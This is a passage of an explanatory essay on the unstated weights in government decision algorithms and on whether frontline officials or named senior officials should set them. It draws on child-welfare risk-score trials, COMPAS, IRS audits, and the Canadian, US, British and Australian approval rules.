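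Specialists read every summary before the officials did and removed the 9 per cent that were inaccurate or missing information. The Home Office then had a sample of the decisions reviewed and found similar quality in both groups. This is reassuring about decisions made with summaries that passed the specialists' check, but it provides little evidence of what would happen if officials received the other 9 per cent too. The 23 minutes also don't include the specialists' reading time. If the department dropped the specialists to save money, it would rely on officials to catch errors by reading the transcript, which they now spend less time doing.

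To keep the pilot technically simple, the designers also left out references to the relevant places in the transcript. Some officials said this reduced the time they saved. It also makes a summary harder to verify, so this technical decision affected both speed and accuracy.

The pilot was too small to reveal much about equity. Officials logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it. Outcomes for the most common nationality did not differ significantly, but the Home Office acknowledges that it could not fully test for differences across all characteristics. Even an extra wrong decision in every 50 cases would probably have gone unnoticed in samples this small.

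The department gave these questions some attention. It recommended continuous monitoring and completed an equality impact assessment, although Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire* reports that it refused to release the assessment to the campaign group Foxglove. Still, there is a precise figure for the time saved but not for the effect on smaller groups of applicants. When an MP asked in March 2026 about the merits of using AI on asylum claims, the minister cited the 23-minute saving in a reply recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026).

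A summary also gives the facts it includes more weight than those it omits. According to a legal opinion reported by EIN, an immigration law information service, the Home Office's AI tools create new text for the official to consider rather than just organising the sources. An applicant who mentioned a threat once, on page 40, depends on the model to include it in the summary.

### Small choices with large effects

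In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help staff decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. When someone calls the county's hotline, the tool gives the family a risk score. *The Devil is in the Details*, a 2023 audit by Gerchick, Jegede and colleagues cited in *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), examines the values embedded in the tool. Several details of the tool look technical but affect whom the county investigates.

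The score estimates how likely a child is to enter foster care within two years, according to *AI Mismatches* (2025). Foster care is easier to count than harm, because the county has a record of every placement. But officials and courts decide those placements. If they have removed children more readily from some kinds of family, a model that predicts placements well will give those families higher scores, even if the children are no more likely to come to harm.

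The county also had to choose what information to use and what staff should do with the result. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes a tool that combines hundreds of pieces of administrative data, including demographics and criminal history, into a single score. County guidelines strongly encourage staff to investigate the highest-scoring cases. The cutoff for this group therefore sets how many needless investigations the county accepts to avoid missing a child in danger.

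Even combining several people's scores requires a judgement. Suppose the benefits office's model scores each adult in a household separately, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of scoring above the threshold. If the programmer uses the highest score in the household, the office will check 10 per cent of single adults, 19 per cent of couples and 27 per cent of households with three adults. A family would be more likely to be checked because a grandparent lives with them. If the programmer uses the average score instead, the office could miss a very risky claimant who lives with two low-risk adults. The programmer has to choose a method, and the choice may never appear in a document that a manager reads.

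Allegheny did more than most places to discuss its tool before using it, spending four years on a process that included an external ethical review. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) points out that the outside stakeholders named in the process evaluation were mainly professionals, such as service providers, advocacy groups and a family court judge. At community meetings, people discussed whether the tool would collect new data about families, and presenters answered that it used only data the county already had. That was a reasonable answer about privacy, but it didn't address what the tool should predict or how many needless investigations are acceptable.

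Sometimes the important detail is what a system treats as normal. *Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019) describes how the US Department of Agriculture used purchase records to look for fraud in food stamps, which help poor people buy groceries. In 2002 the department barred several shops that served mostly Muslim East African communities from accepting food stamps. The system had flagged large purchases made minutes apart and payments in whole dollars.

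The purchases had innocent explanations. Women from these communities often shopped together, and because many lacked transport, they made fewer trips and bought more each time. Some bought a whole goat to freeze, or ordered meat by the dollar instead of by the pound. The designers had used one model of suspicious behaviour for every shop in the country, so a small group with different habits looked like criminals.

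### Settings that come with the product

A public body that buys a system may not know its settings. A Wisconsin defendant named Loomis challenged the use of COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending from the dispute over error rates, in his sentencing. When he asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case, the federal government's lawyer conceded that the use of gender in such assessments raised "a serious constitutional question". But he argued that this was the wrong case for settling it, because it was unclear how COMPAS accounted for gender. The court declined to hear the case.

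Wisconsin said that the tool used the same assessment for everyone and then compared each offender with a "norming" group of the same gender. If a raw score of 30 were higher than 90 per cent of women's scores but only 60 per cent of men's, a woman and a man who both scored 30 would be ranked very differently. Ranking the woman as the higher risk would make predictions more accurate only if women with a given raw score reoffend more often than men with the same score. Ranking offenders by gender is also hard to reconcile with Wisconsin's rule that judges may not use gender as a sentencing factor. Someone had to decide how to resolve the conflict between accuracy and equal treatment, but Mulligan and Bamberger found no evidence that the state had ever deliberated about it. They conclude that Wisconsin left the decision to the supplier.

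Wisconsin had not tested whether COMPAS worked on its own offenders, although a report had advised it to. The state's Supreme Court allowed judges to keep using the tool, provided they received warnings about the missing test and the secrecy of the model.

Some evidence suggests that this kind of ignorance was common. In a 2018 study that Mulligan and Bamberger describe, the law professors Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman sent open-records requests about six algorithmic programs to 42 agencies in 23 states. Only Allegheny County could supply both its algorithm, including the weight of each factor, and substantial detail about how its developers had built it. Most agencies had no record of what problem the model was supposed to solve or how they would measure success.

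Mulligan and Bamberger go further and claim that governments have no input into suppliers' thresholds or their preferences between false positives and false negatives. Missing records don't prove this, because some officials may have discussed these choices without writing anything down, and agencies can use exemptions in public-records laws to withhold records. But an office that can't produce its reasons can't defend them to a claimant, and its next manager won't know there was a decision to revisit.

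Suppliers can also bring in assumptions from far outside government. Dozens of American police departments bought PredPol, which predicts crime with a model designed for earthquakes. The model treats some crimes as aftershocks, which become less likely with time and distance from an earlier crime. That may work for some burglaries, but a department that sends officers to the predicted locations has adopted this theory for every crime in the system. Rubenstein (2020) argues in *Federal Procurement of Artificial Intelligence* that governments that buy AI often acquire its designers' policy choices too. An agency that builds on a general-purpose model also takes on priorities that the developer trained into it.

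A supplier can change the settings after the purchase. Suppose the benefits office's supplier issues an update that removes the "pay now" recommendation for claims with middling scores. Caseworkers can still pay these claims at once, but without a recommendation to support them, many will order a check to be safe. Waiting times rise, although the office's written policy has not changed.

Agencies that control their own models can make such changes quietly too. Mulligan and Bamberger report that the IRS treats its predictive modelling as internal enforcement policy, which doesn't require public feedback during development. They argue that such choices are policy and should go through policymaking procedures. Settings can also stay in place for decades because nobody revisits them. According to Financial Planning's *IRS tax audits may show unintended racial, ethnic bias*, GAO found that the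 IRS's main system for selecting returns contained risk scores that varied by sex and had not been updated since 2001.

### Officials have unstated weights too

A defender of these systems could reply that removing the software wouldn't remove the hidden weights. The Dutch official who decided that a student with a car needed no grant was applying a weight that no law contained. A caseworker who checks more claims on a quiet Tuesday than on a busy Friday has changed her threshold, perhaps without knowing it. With software, someone can at least look up the threshold, and researchers can rerun the code with a different one.

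The tax studies support part of this argument. Black and colleagues found that their approximation of the IRS's older model generally selected more people at higher incomes. But in 2014 the IRS audited the lowest earners at a higher rate than any other group except people earning nearly $1 million. The extra audits of poor people may therefore have come from decisions outside the model.

The IRS had chosen, for instance, to audit low earners mainly by mail and to treat a failure to reply as an admission of error. One study that Black and colleagues cite found that up to 75 per cent of EITC mail audits ended in a finding of noncompliance because of a missing reply, undeliverable mail or an insufficient response. Such audits look cheap and productive, which gives the IRS a reason to do more of them. According to an advisory subcommittee's letter published by the Treasury Department (2024),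 the IRS had also made a habit of taking a fixed number of cases from streams of returns that changed during the tax season, and so picked too many from some streams. It has since begun to adjust its selection as the returns come in.

Researchers could also ask what would have happened to the same taxpayers under a different target. It is much harder to rerun a year of decisions by several thousand caseworkers with one of their priorities changed.

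Code that can be inspected in principle is little help to people who can't get it. COMPAS's formula was a trade secret, and the IRS keeps its selection methods confidential so that people can't game them. The IRS's code alone would not have revealed the racial disparity in audits, because it didn't include race. To detect it, Elzayn and colleagues needed government data on millions of people, a method for estimating race, and thousands of random audits. Few people who receive an unexpected letter from a benefits office have access to such resources.

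Software also applies the same weight to every case, whereas officials vary. This improves consistency, but a bad default affects everybody at once, with fewer colleagues whose different habits might offset it. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites a study of the Allegheny tool which found that decisions based on the tool alone would have been racially biased and that staff reduced the bias by overriding it. They did so with little knowledge of its settings. Another study cited in the paper found that the county's call screeners had received minimal information about how the tool worked and had made a game of trying to figure it out, even though the county could give researchers the weight of every factor.

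## The view that the official handling the case should decide

The call screeners in Allegheny County could override a score, although no one had properly explained to them how the tool produced it. Some people would improve the explanation and let the screeners keep that power. They think the official handling a case should decide how much speed, accuracy, consistency and equity count in it, and should treat the model's score as advice.

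The best argument for this view is that nobody can set weights in advance that suit every case. Suppose the benefits office's model flags a claim because the claimant's earnings doubled in March. The caseworker finds a letter in the file from the employer, explaining that it paid February's wages late. She also learns that the claimant will lose her flat on Friday if the rent doesn't arrive. The model had neither fact. The office could add rules about late wages and evictions, but it would soon meet a case that neither rule covered.

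The political scientist Michael Lipsky used the term street-level bureaucrats for people like this caseworker, including teachers, judges, police officers and social workers, who apply public policy to individuals. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, draws on Lipsky to describe how they can't escape having to both treat everyone equally by following rules and respond to the person in front of them, when doing more of one means doing less of the other. Since policies tend to have vague and conflicting goals, somebody has to settle the conflict when a case arrives, and the frontline official is the person present to do it.

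A separate, moral argument for letting the caseworker decide would hold even if the caseworker had no information that the model lacked. Green cites Reuben Binns (2020), who argues that individual justice requires human judgement when a decision involves ethics and context. A model assesses a claimant by comparing her with past claimants. Even if that comparison is right nine times out of ten, the claimant can reasonably want someone to consider whether it is wrong in her case, and to have the power to act if it is.

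Discretion has also often led to inconsistent decisions. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) cites research that found unjustified variation between officials, and in the same official's decisions over time, in areas from immigration to food inspection. Considering individual circumstances can also lead to arbitrary decisions, as with the Dutch official who cut a girl's student grant because she could sew.

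### What the law requires

European law gives humans a role in automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. This right has exceptions, such as when national law authorises the decision and provides safeguards.

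The word "solely" leaves a loophole, because an agency could employ someone just to click "confirm" and claim that a human had decided. Green reports that European and British data protection regulators expect the human's involvement to be more than token. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the organisation that receives the score draws strongly on it.

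Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These include systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. The Act became law in 2024, but no office has to comply with this article yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

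Similar rules exist well beyond Europe. Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other official texts about human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, 14 emphasise that staff keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. These rules mostly protect an official's power to depart from the model, but they give no guidance on which objective should take priority when she does.

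### Twelve minutes a case in Douglas County

Some of the most detailed evidence on how officials use this power comes from American child protection. When a teacher, doctor or neighbour reports that a child may be at risk, staff decide whether to investigate the family or close the report. In February 2019 Douglas County, Colorado, began a year-long randomised trial of a risk score for these decisions, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*. The centre developed the tool with the county.

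Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed word-for-word transcripts of the meetings where teams made these decisions. The usable recordings covered 41 meetings and 207 reports. The county had randomly assigned some teams to see the score, so only some of the reports came with one.

The score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted whether the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. The model calculated it from 460 pieces of information about the family's past and did not use the new report. The chance of removal was less than 5 per cent for a child who scored below 9 and 35 per cent for a child who scored 20.

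Teams spent an average of 12 minutes on a report. They went through the family's history, read the new report and discussed it. Teams in the trial's treatment group then looked up the score before making their final decision. What they did next depended on the score:

- If the score agreed with the team's view, staff noted this and moved on. The researchers never saw anyone question a score that agreed with them.
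- If the score was in the middle of the range, staff mostly ignored it. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number" and another described such scores as useless.
- If the score contradicted the team's view, staff usually explained why the model was wrong and kept their decision.

The explanations were often sensible. One team closed a report despite a score of 19 because the team thought old concerns, which the agency had already investigated, had raised the score. Another thought a score was too high because it reflected allegations against a biological parent with whom the child no longer stayed overnight. But staff were partly guessing. They had received three hours of training, and some admitted they hadn't read the materials. Some assumed the score included parents' criminal records, which it did not.

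Only two decisions changed because of a high score. In one, the team had decided to close a report of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker urged colleagues to take more seriously the possibility that someone had caused the child's cuts. In the other, the team had decided to close a report of sexual abuse because another report about the child was already open. A score of 20 made a caseworker uncomfortable, and the team asked the colleagues handling the open report to combine the two.

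Two out of 207 would be a misleading rate because many of those reports had no score. Eiermann and colleagues also tested whether higher scores went with more investigations and found no significant association. But their estimate is imprecise. For a family that scored ten points higher, it is compatible with odds of investigation from about 60 per cent lower to about 80 per cent higher. The transcripts are better evidence because they show staff seeing a score that conflicted with their judgement and giving reasons to set it aside. But the transcripts come from one county soon after the tool was introduced, and the staff knew that researchers were recording them.

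The wider trial supports the same conclusion. Eiermann and colleagues, three of whom also wrote the article on the trial's results, describe its impact as unexpectedly modest. Staff who could see scores were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases and no less likely to close low-risk ones.

### Fewer injuries in another county

A trial in another, larger Colorado county produced much more encouraging results. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomly assigned whether teams could see a similar score when discussing each of 4,681 children. Staff didn't have to consult the score and kept full control over whom to investigate. Children whose scores were available went on to have 29 per cent fewer hospital visits for injuries, a reduction of 6 percentage points, although the overall rate of investigation didn't change.

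The teams achieved this without investigating more of the high-scoring children. Their notes show that they paid more attention to what was new in the report, to who had custody and to every child in the household. Grimon and Mills suggest that because the score saved staff the work of piecing together a family's history, they could spend more of the discussion on the current allegation. They also estimate that forcing staff to investigate every child above a certain score would probably not help, because staff with the tool picked out high-scoring children who came to little harm.

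This is the strongest evidence for leaving the decision with the frontline official, but some of it is weak. Grimon and Mills chose which children to include in the main hospital results after they had planned the study, though they report that the results hold up in the full sample. They also found that the tool reduced excess investigations of Black children, but only about 170 of the children (3.6 per cent) were recorded as Black. They could only estimate how a purely automatic system would compare, because the trial never let the algorithm decide alone.

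The timing of the score may help explain why the two counties differed. In Douglas County, teams looked at the score after they had formed a view, so they took it as a challenge to a decision they had more or less made. In the other county, someone read out the scores after the new allegation and before the team deliberated. Neither trial varied the timing, so this is a guess. Staff in the other county had also helped design their tool and knew what went into it.

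Other studies of tools in everyday use have found small effects. Haim and Vaithianathan studied a large western county whose software could display scores in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Across about 130,000 observations, access to the score made staff somewhat less likely to investigate low-risk reports but didn't affect high-risk ones, and the effect faded after the early months. Vaithianathan works at the centre that builds such tools, so she had no obvious reason to understate their influence. *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* (Eiermann, 2024) examined tools that staff use later, during investigations. Across 121 counties, adopting them reduced the share of investigations that confirmed maltreatment by about 1 per cent, though the effect varied by county.

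### Overrides that helped and overrides that widened gaps

An official who rarely follows the score may be correcting its mistakes or adding her own. A technical fault in Allegheny County's tool let researchers examine this directly. The fault fed wrong data into the model for some families, so staff saw a different score from the one the model should have produced. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* compares how staff responded to the correct and incorrect scores.

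The tool labels the highest-scoring reports "mandatory", and staff need a supervisor's approval to close them. Staff investigated 66 per cent of all reports with this label, but only 57 per cent of those that had it because of the fault. They were better at spotting scores that were too low, so they protected children whose risk had been understated more reliably than families whose risk had been overstated. Among reports that showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and around 30 per cent of the rest. Scores that were too high made little difference to their decisions except at the top of the range.

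Staff could catch wrong scores because they still had access to the original records and had made such decisions for years without a score. People hired after the tool arrived may not be as good at it. The study counts a score as right if the model would have produced it from correct data, so it shows only that officials can catch errors caused by bad inputs. That is easier than noticing that a model predicts the wrong thing.

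Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, examined two years of decisions in the same county. If the county had followed the tool automatically, it would have investigated Black children at a rate 20 percentage points higher than white children. Staff who used the tool but made their own decisions reduced the gap to 9 points by looking at each family as a whole and adjusting for what they thought the tool got wrong.

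The tool was better than the staff at predicting the outcomes it was built to predict, such as removal from home. Cheng and colleagues respond that staff had a different goal. This is plausible because an investigation is supposed to depend on whether a child is in danger now. A smaller racial gap doesn't prove that the decisions were better either. As Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, a gap may be justified if one group of children faces greater risk.

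In criminal courts, overrides have tended to widen racial gaps. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* summarises Alex Albright's study of bail decisions in Kentucky, which found that the racial gap in incarceration grew after judges began to receive risk scores. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Green cites similar findings, by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac among others, that judges often detained people whom the tool recommended releasing and treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

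It isn't clear why Allegheny's call screeners narrowed a gap while judges widened one. In Allegheny, a caseworker makes a recommendation and a supervisor makes the final decision, whereas a judge usually decides alone. A judge's mistaken releases are also more visible than mistaken detentions, because newspapers may report a crime committed by a released defendant, but nobody reports on a detained defendant who would have behaved well at home.

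Officials can also change the outcome before there is a score to override. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, interviewed 74 people who work with pretrial risk scores, most of them in Virginia. Officers there who disagree with a recommendation have to explain why to the court in writing, but they also decide how to fill in the form. One question is whether the defendant is employed, which officers are trained to define as 20 hours of work a week. One officer said he cared whether a person's time had structure, not whether they paid tax on their wages. That may well be a fairer test, but the judge sees only the score and does not know the officer used it.

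### Whether oversight makes bad systems look safe

Green accepts that officials should respond to individual circumstances, but he objects to governments treating an official's power to override an algorithm as a sufficient safeguard. He argues that most research shows people can't reliably judge when to override. They follow wrong advice, reject good advice, and unknowingly give more weight to whatever the algorithm emphasises. London police, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Explanations don't necessarily help, because in some experiments they made people trust wrong recommendations more.

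Green also argues that if everyone believes a human will catch the mistakes, an agency can adopt a system that it would otherwise have had to fix or abandon. When something goes wrong, the blame then falls on the lowest-ranking person involved. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the companies that produced the system blamed its operators. The detective had done a poor job, but he hadn't decided to buy the software, and the chief himself had put its error rate at 96 per cent.

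As another example, Green cites the Wisconsin ruling that let judges use COMPAS. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a tool that never changes a sentence is useless. If COMPAS does change sentences, the court needed to ask whether it was good enough to do so, and the judge's discretion doesn't show that it was.

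Defenders of frontline authority can reply that these are failures of design. Agencies can ask staff to record their own view before they see the score, require written reasons for overrides and give people enough time. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, adds that agencies should test whether staff can still detect errors after months of using a system. In his research, tools that gave people direct answers were associated with growing reliance, and people then missed even obvious mistakes. Green agrees that some of these remedies could help but doubts that they can solve the problem. Training reduces people's tendency to defer to machines without eliminating it, and checking a prediction can be harder than making one.

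The child protection studies suggest that Green is too pessimistic about what officials can do. Staff in Douglas County formed their own view first and didn't defer to the tool. If anything, they ignored it so often that the county got little for its money. Grimon and Mills show that officials can keep their independence and still benefit from a score. But these teams had several people and time to talk, which many offices don't have. Allegheny County (2024) reports more than 80 screening decisions a day. In the benefits office, reviewing 3,500 flagged claims a month at 12 minutes each would take 700 hours, or about five full-time caseworkers. At three minutes each, it would take 175 hours, and a manager who is short of staff could make that cut without changing the oversight policy.

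Green's political argument is that even reliable oversight by officials would reduce the accountability of the leaders and suppliers who chose the system, and nothing in the Colorado trials contradicts this. He proposes that agencies should have to justify an algorithm publicly, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and win approval before they use it. People well above the caseworker would then make the most important decision, which is whether to use the algorithm at all.

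### What an override leaves in place

An override settles one case but does not change the threshold. Each month the benefits office's model flags 1,400 correct claims from irregular and steady earners. Suppose skilled caseworkers release half of those in each group after a quick look, sparing 700 people a full check. The next month the model will flag another 1,400 correct claims, and caseworkers will have to find the same kinds of mistakes again.

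The unfairness between the groups also remains. The share of correct claims given a full check would fall from 31 to about 16 per cent among irregular earners, and from 12 to 6 per cent among steady earners. Irregular earners would still be more than two and a half times as likely to face one. To equalise the rates, caseworkers would have to release about 81 per cent of the irregular earners' correct claims and 50 per cent of the steady earners'. No caseworker could aim for this, because she sees one file at a time and cannot know either rate.

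Equity and consistency are properties of many decisions taken together, so an official who handles individual cases is badly placed to balance them. She can judge whether a claimant should wait for a more thorough check, but she can't easily see that the extra hour she spends on him delays someone else, or that a colleague would have released the claim at once. Allegheny's staff narrowed a racial gap without being given a target, but Kentucky's judges had the same kind of freedom and widened one.

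Overrides also don't correct the 900 claims with errors that the office pays each month without checking. A system that acts continuously may never pause for anyone to review a case.

Even when officials can override a model, the rules for doing so reflect someone else's priorities. In Allegheny, staff need a supervisor's approval to close a report labelled mandatory, but not to investigate a low-scoring family. This makes a high score harder to overrule than a low one, which favours catching more children in danger even if it means more needless investigations. The call screener didn't choose that priority, though it may be the right one.

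Overrides would be more useful if offices learned from them. If caseworkers recorded releasing 300 claims in a month because an employer had paid wages late, the office could correct the model or change the threshold for such claims. Caseworkers don't have power over the model, so someone who does would have to read their reasons and act on them.

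## The view that a named senior official should decide

A caseworker who keeps releasing claims because employers paid wages late needs someone above her to change the model. Supporters of the second view think the same person should set the weights from the start and sign for them.

The office's threshold applies to all 10,000 monthly claims, so it makes sense for someone who can see all of them to set it. The director of the benefits office can ask for figures that no caseworker has. She can learn, for example, that irregular earners with correct claims face far more checks than steady earners do, or that an extra hour on each file adds a week to the queue.

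The director also controls the budget. When a hiring freeze halves the number of checks, a programmer can only move the threshold, but she can also bring in staff from another team or tell the minister that the freeze will cost more than it saves.

A minister or a parliamentary committee can also question the named official, which rarely happens to a programmer or a supplier. Ofqual's chair had to explain the 2020 exam grades to MPs, and the head of the IRS wrote to Congress about racial disparities in audits and promised changes. Both had the power to change the system, although they gave their explanations only after the harm. An official who has signed the decision will also find it harder to blame a subordinate, as Detroit's police chief did when he blamed a detective for a wrongful arrest that began with bad software.

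### Approval in Canada

Canada makes approval more demanding as the stakes rise. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in 2019, binds most federal departments. It covers systems that make decisions about people and systems that produce assessments to support those decisions. It would therefore cover the benefits office's risk score, even though a caseworker decides every flagged claim. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines these decisions broadly, as any that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests.

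Responsibility normally falls on the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, a civil servant one rank below the head of the department. Before the system goes into use, this official must complete and publish a questionnaire. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, as of May 2026 the questionnaire had 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about what the department is doing to reduce the risk, worth up to 77. The risk score puts the system into one of four levels.

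The 2023 version of Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making required no approval for systems at the two lower levels. In November 2024, the Government of Canada's draft *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* proposed that the assistant deputy minister approve them.

| Impact level | Share of maximum risk score | Approval, 2023 text | Approval, 2024 draft | Must a human make the final decision? |
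|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or none | 0–25% | None | Assistant deputy minister | No |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | None | Assistant deputy minister | No |
| III, high | 51–75% | Head of department | Head of department | Yes |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | Treasury Board | Treasury Board | Yes |

The Treasury Board is a committee of cabinet ministers, so elected politicians approve the riskiest systems.

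The gap at the lower levels affected benefits. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a tool to reduce a backlog in Employment Insurance, the country's unemployment benefit, lists "None" under approval to operate. It also allows decisions without direct human involvement. The directive didn't require any manager to approve the tool, though managers may well have discussed it carefully.

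The Canadian government amended the directive in June 2025, partly to "strengthen senior-level accountability", according to its *Progress on AI in government*. Departments must now "review, approve and update" their published assessments on a schedule, and whenever the system's functions or scope change. Under a proposal in the 2024 draft, they would also record complaints, unexpected effects and human overrides, and use these records to correct the system. In the benefits office, that would bring the caseworkers' notes about late wages to someone who could act on them.

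### How a questionnaire sets the level of approval

The score determines who approves the system, so the questionnaire's weights matter. Questions about data can contribute at most 55 points, and questions about the impact on people at most 52. If a department earns at least 80 per cent of the points available for reducing risk, it may deduct 15 per cent from its risk score.

Suppose the benefits office's model scores 90 points out of 169, or 53 per cent. That is level III, so the head of the department has to approve it and a human must make every final decision. If the office earns 62 of the 77 points for reducing risk, the model's score falls to 76.5, or 45 per cent. That is level II, where neither requirement applies. Consultation accounts for only 10 of the 77 points, so the office could qualify for this lower score without consulting anyone.

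Some deduction is reasonable, since a department that tests its data and offers a good appeals process has made the system safer. The instruction to choose the lowest-scoring option when the team can't answer a question is harder to defend. On a question about risk, that option describes the least risky system, so a team that has never looked into how long the effects of a wrong decision last could get a lower level of scrutiny than one that has found that they last for years.

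The directive aims for "more efficient, accurate, consistent and interpretable decisions" and doesn't rank these objectives. In the 2023 text, the official's duties include testing for bias, monitoring outcomes, consulting lawyers, training staff and telling people how to challenge a decision. The official could carry out all of these duties without choosing how many needless checks to accept for each error caught, giving reasons for that choice, or even learning what the threshold is.

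The 2023 text has no procedure for waiving a requirement in a particular case, although a law or cabinet order can exclude an institution. The Treasury Board can impose consequences on departments that don't comply.

### The United States, Britain and Australia

The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, requires federal agencies to have a chief AI officer and to follow minimum practices for high-impact uses of AI. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The practices include testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring and human oversight. The chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing if following it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. It is awkward that the same officer is also supposed to promote the agency's use of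 AI.

The US government's inventory lists 3,611 AI uses, of which 445, or 12 per cent, are high-impact. Senior officials across the government could realistically study 445 files, but probably not 3,611. But the agencies decide which uses are high-impact, so the stricter practices don't apply to a system that its agency classifies as routine.

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, addresses trade-offs more directly in its guidance on AI and data protection. It asks organisations to identify them, set clear lines of accountability for the final decision, document that decision and review it regularly. One trade-off it discusses is that collecting more personal data can make a model more accurate but also more intrusive. The guidance focuses on data protection, so it would only partly cover a conflict between waiting times and missed errors.

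Australia's policy on the responsible use of AI in government requires agencies to name officials accountable for carrying out the policy across the agency. A second version, which took effect in December 2025, adds a named owner for each AI use within its scope. Ministers then know whom to call when something goes wrong, but naming an owner doesn't settle how that person should choose between objectives.

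The American and Canadian rules mainly address whether a system's risks are acceptable and under control. A director can answer that question honestly and still leave the balance between objectives to a default. The British guidance comes closest to requiring a decision about that balance.

### A method for the person who signs

An official who does have to choose needs some way to compare a family's distress with a shorter queue. De Fine Licht and Folland (2025), in *AI in Public Decision-Making*, offer public administrators a method with five steps:

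1. List the harms and benefits, and measure how they affect people's well-being.
2. Judge how much each one matters.
3. Check the system for accuracy, fairness, legality and similar requirements.
4. Eliminate options that are clearly worse than others.
5. Settle what is left through fair deliberation.

In the second step, officials score each effect from 1 to 5 on severity, inevitability and redundancy. A harm counts for more if it is severe, if it could have been avoided, and if it would not have happened anyway. The paper also suggests multiplying harms by 1.5, so that they count for more than benefits of the same size, and says that agencies should adjust this figure to their circumstances. Suppose a new procedure would pay 1,000 people a day sooner and 700 people a day later. The benefits outweigh the harms by 1,000 to 700, but the multiplier raises the harms to 1,050, which is more than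 the benefits. Someone has to answer for the multiplier too, because it is also a weight.

The fourth step uses three rules from decision theory. Dominance removes an option that is worse than another in some respect and better in none. Supervaluationism deals with vague words like "fairness" by removing an option that does worse than another under every reasonable definition. Maximality keeps any option that isn't clearly worse than another, so the official doesn't have to find a single best one. In *Resolving value conflicts in public AI governance*, de Fine Licht (2025) also applies these rules to a system at Sweden's public employment service.

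The rules are useful, but they can hide a choice that a person has to make. De Fine Licht and Folland imagine a city with four ways to allocate public housing: an accurate but opaque model that uses social media data, a simpler model that uses only data people have agreed to share, a points system, and the existing first-come-first-served queue. The dominance rule removes the queue because the queue is less accurate and less equal. But the queue needs hardly any personal data, so an official who cared about privacy would not consider it worse in every respect. The second rule removes the opaque model only after someone has decided that the city must not use data without consent.

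The simpler model and the points system remain, and the rules give no way to choose between them. For conflicts like this one, between fundamental values such as privacy and equality, both papers recommend that the people concerned deliberate and then decide by a method such as voting. Those people should be able to see the reasons for the decision and challenge it. This limits the senior official's authority, because she can reject the bad options herself, but under this method she would settle the hardest choices by running a fair process and accepting its result.

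### The Dutch example

De Fine Licht and Folland illustrate their method with two Dutch cases. From 2014 to 2020 the government used SyRI, a system that linked data from several agencies to detect welfare fraud. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that it violated the right to private life because it did not properly balance preventing fraud against protecting privacy. In the childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud and ruined some of them financially. The two cases involved different systems, but the paper applies the five steps to them together.

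The expected benefits were better fraud detection, protection of public money and deterrence. The harms were intrusions into privacy, disproportionate targeting of poor areas, and debt and distress for the accused families. The paper gives these harms hypothetical scores of 5 for severity, 4 for inevitability and 5 for non-redundancy. The 4 presumably means that the harms were largely avoidable. The paper concludes that such serious and predictable harms outweigh modest gains in efficiency.

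The systems also fail the third step. SyRI used secret indicators and lacked a data protection assessment for each project, and people affected by the childcare scandal had no adequate way to appeal. Dominance then rules out both designs, on the grounds that alternatives such as targeted audits or human screening performed at least as well without discriminating. Affected people, advocacy groups and experts would help choose between redesigned versions.

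The verdict is surely right, but the example is easy because the scores reflect what everyone knew after the scandal. An official deciding in 2014 might have given severity a 2. De Fine Licht and Folland give no figures to show that the alternatives performed as well, and they note that error rates were missing. Without error rates, an official at the time could not have made that comparison. They acknowledge that the case does not validate their method, and they propose pilot studies in government agencies.

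### A decision record for the benefits office

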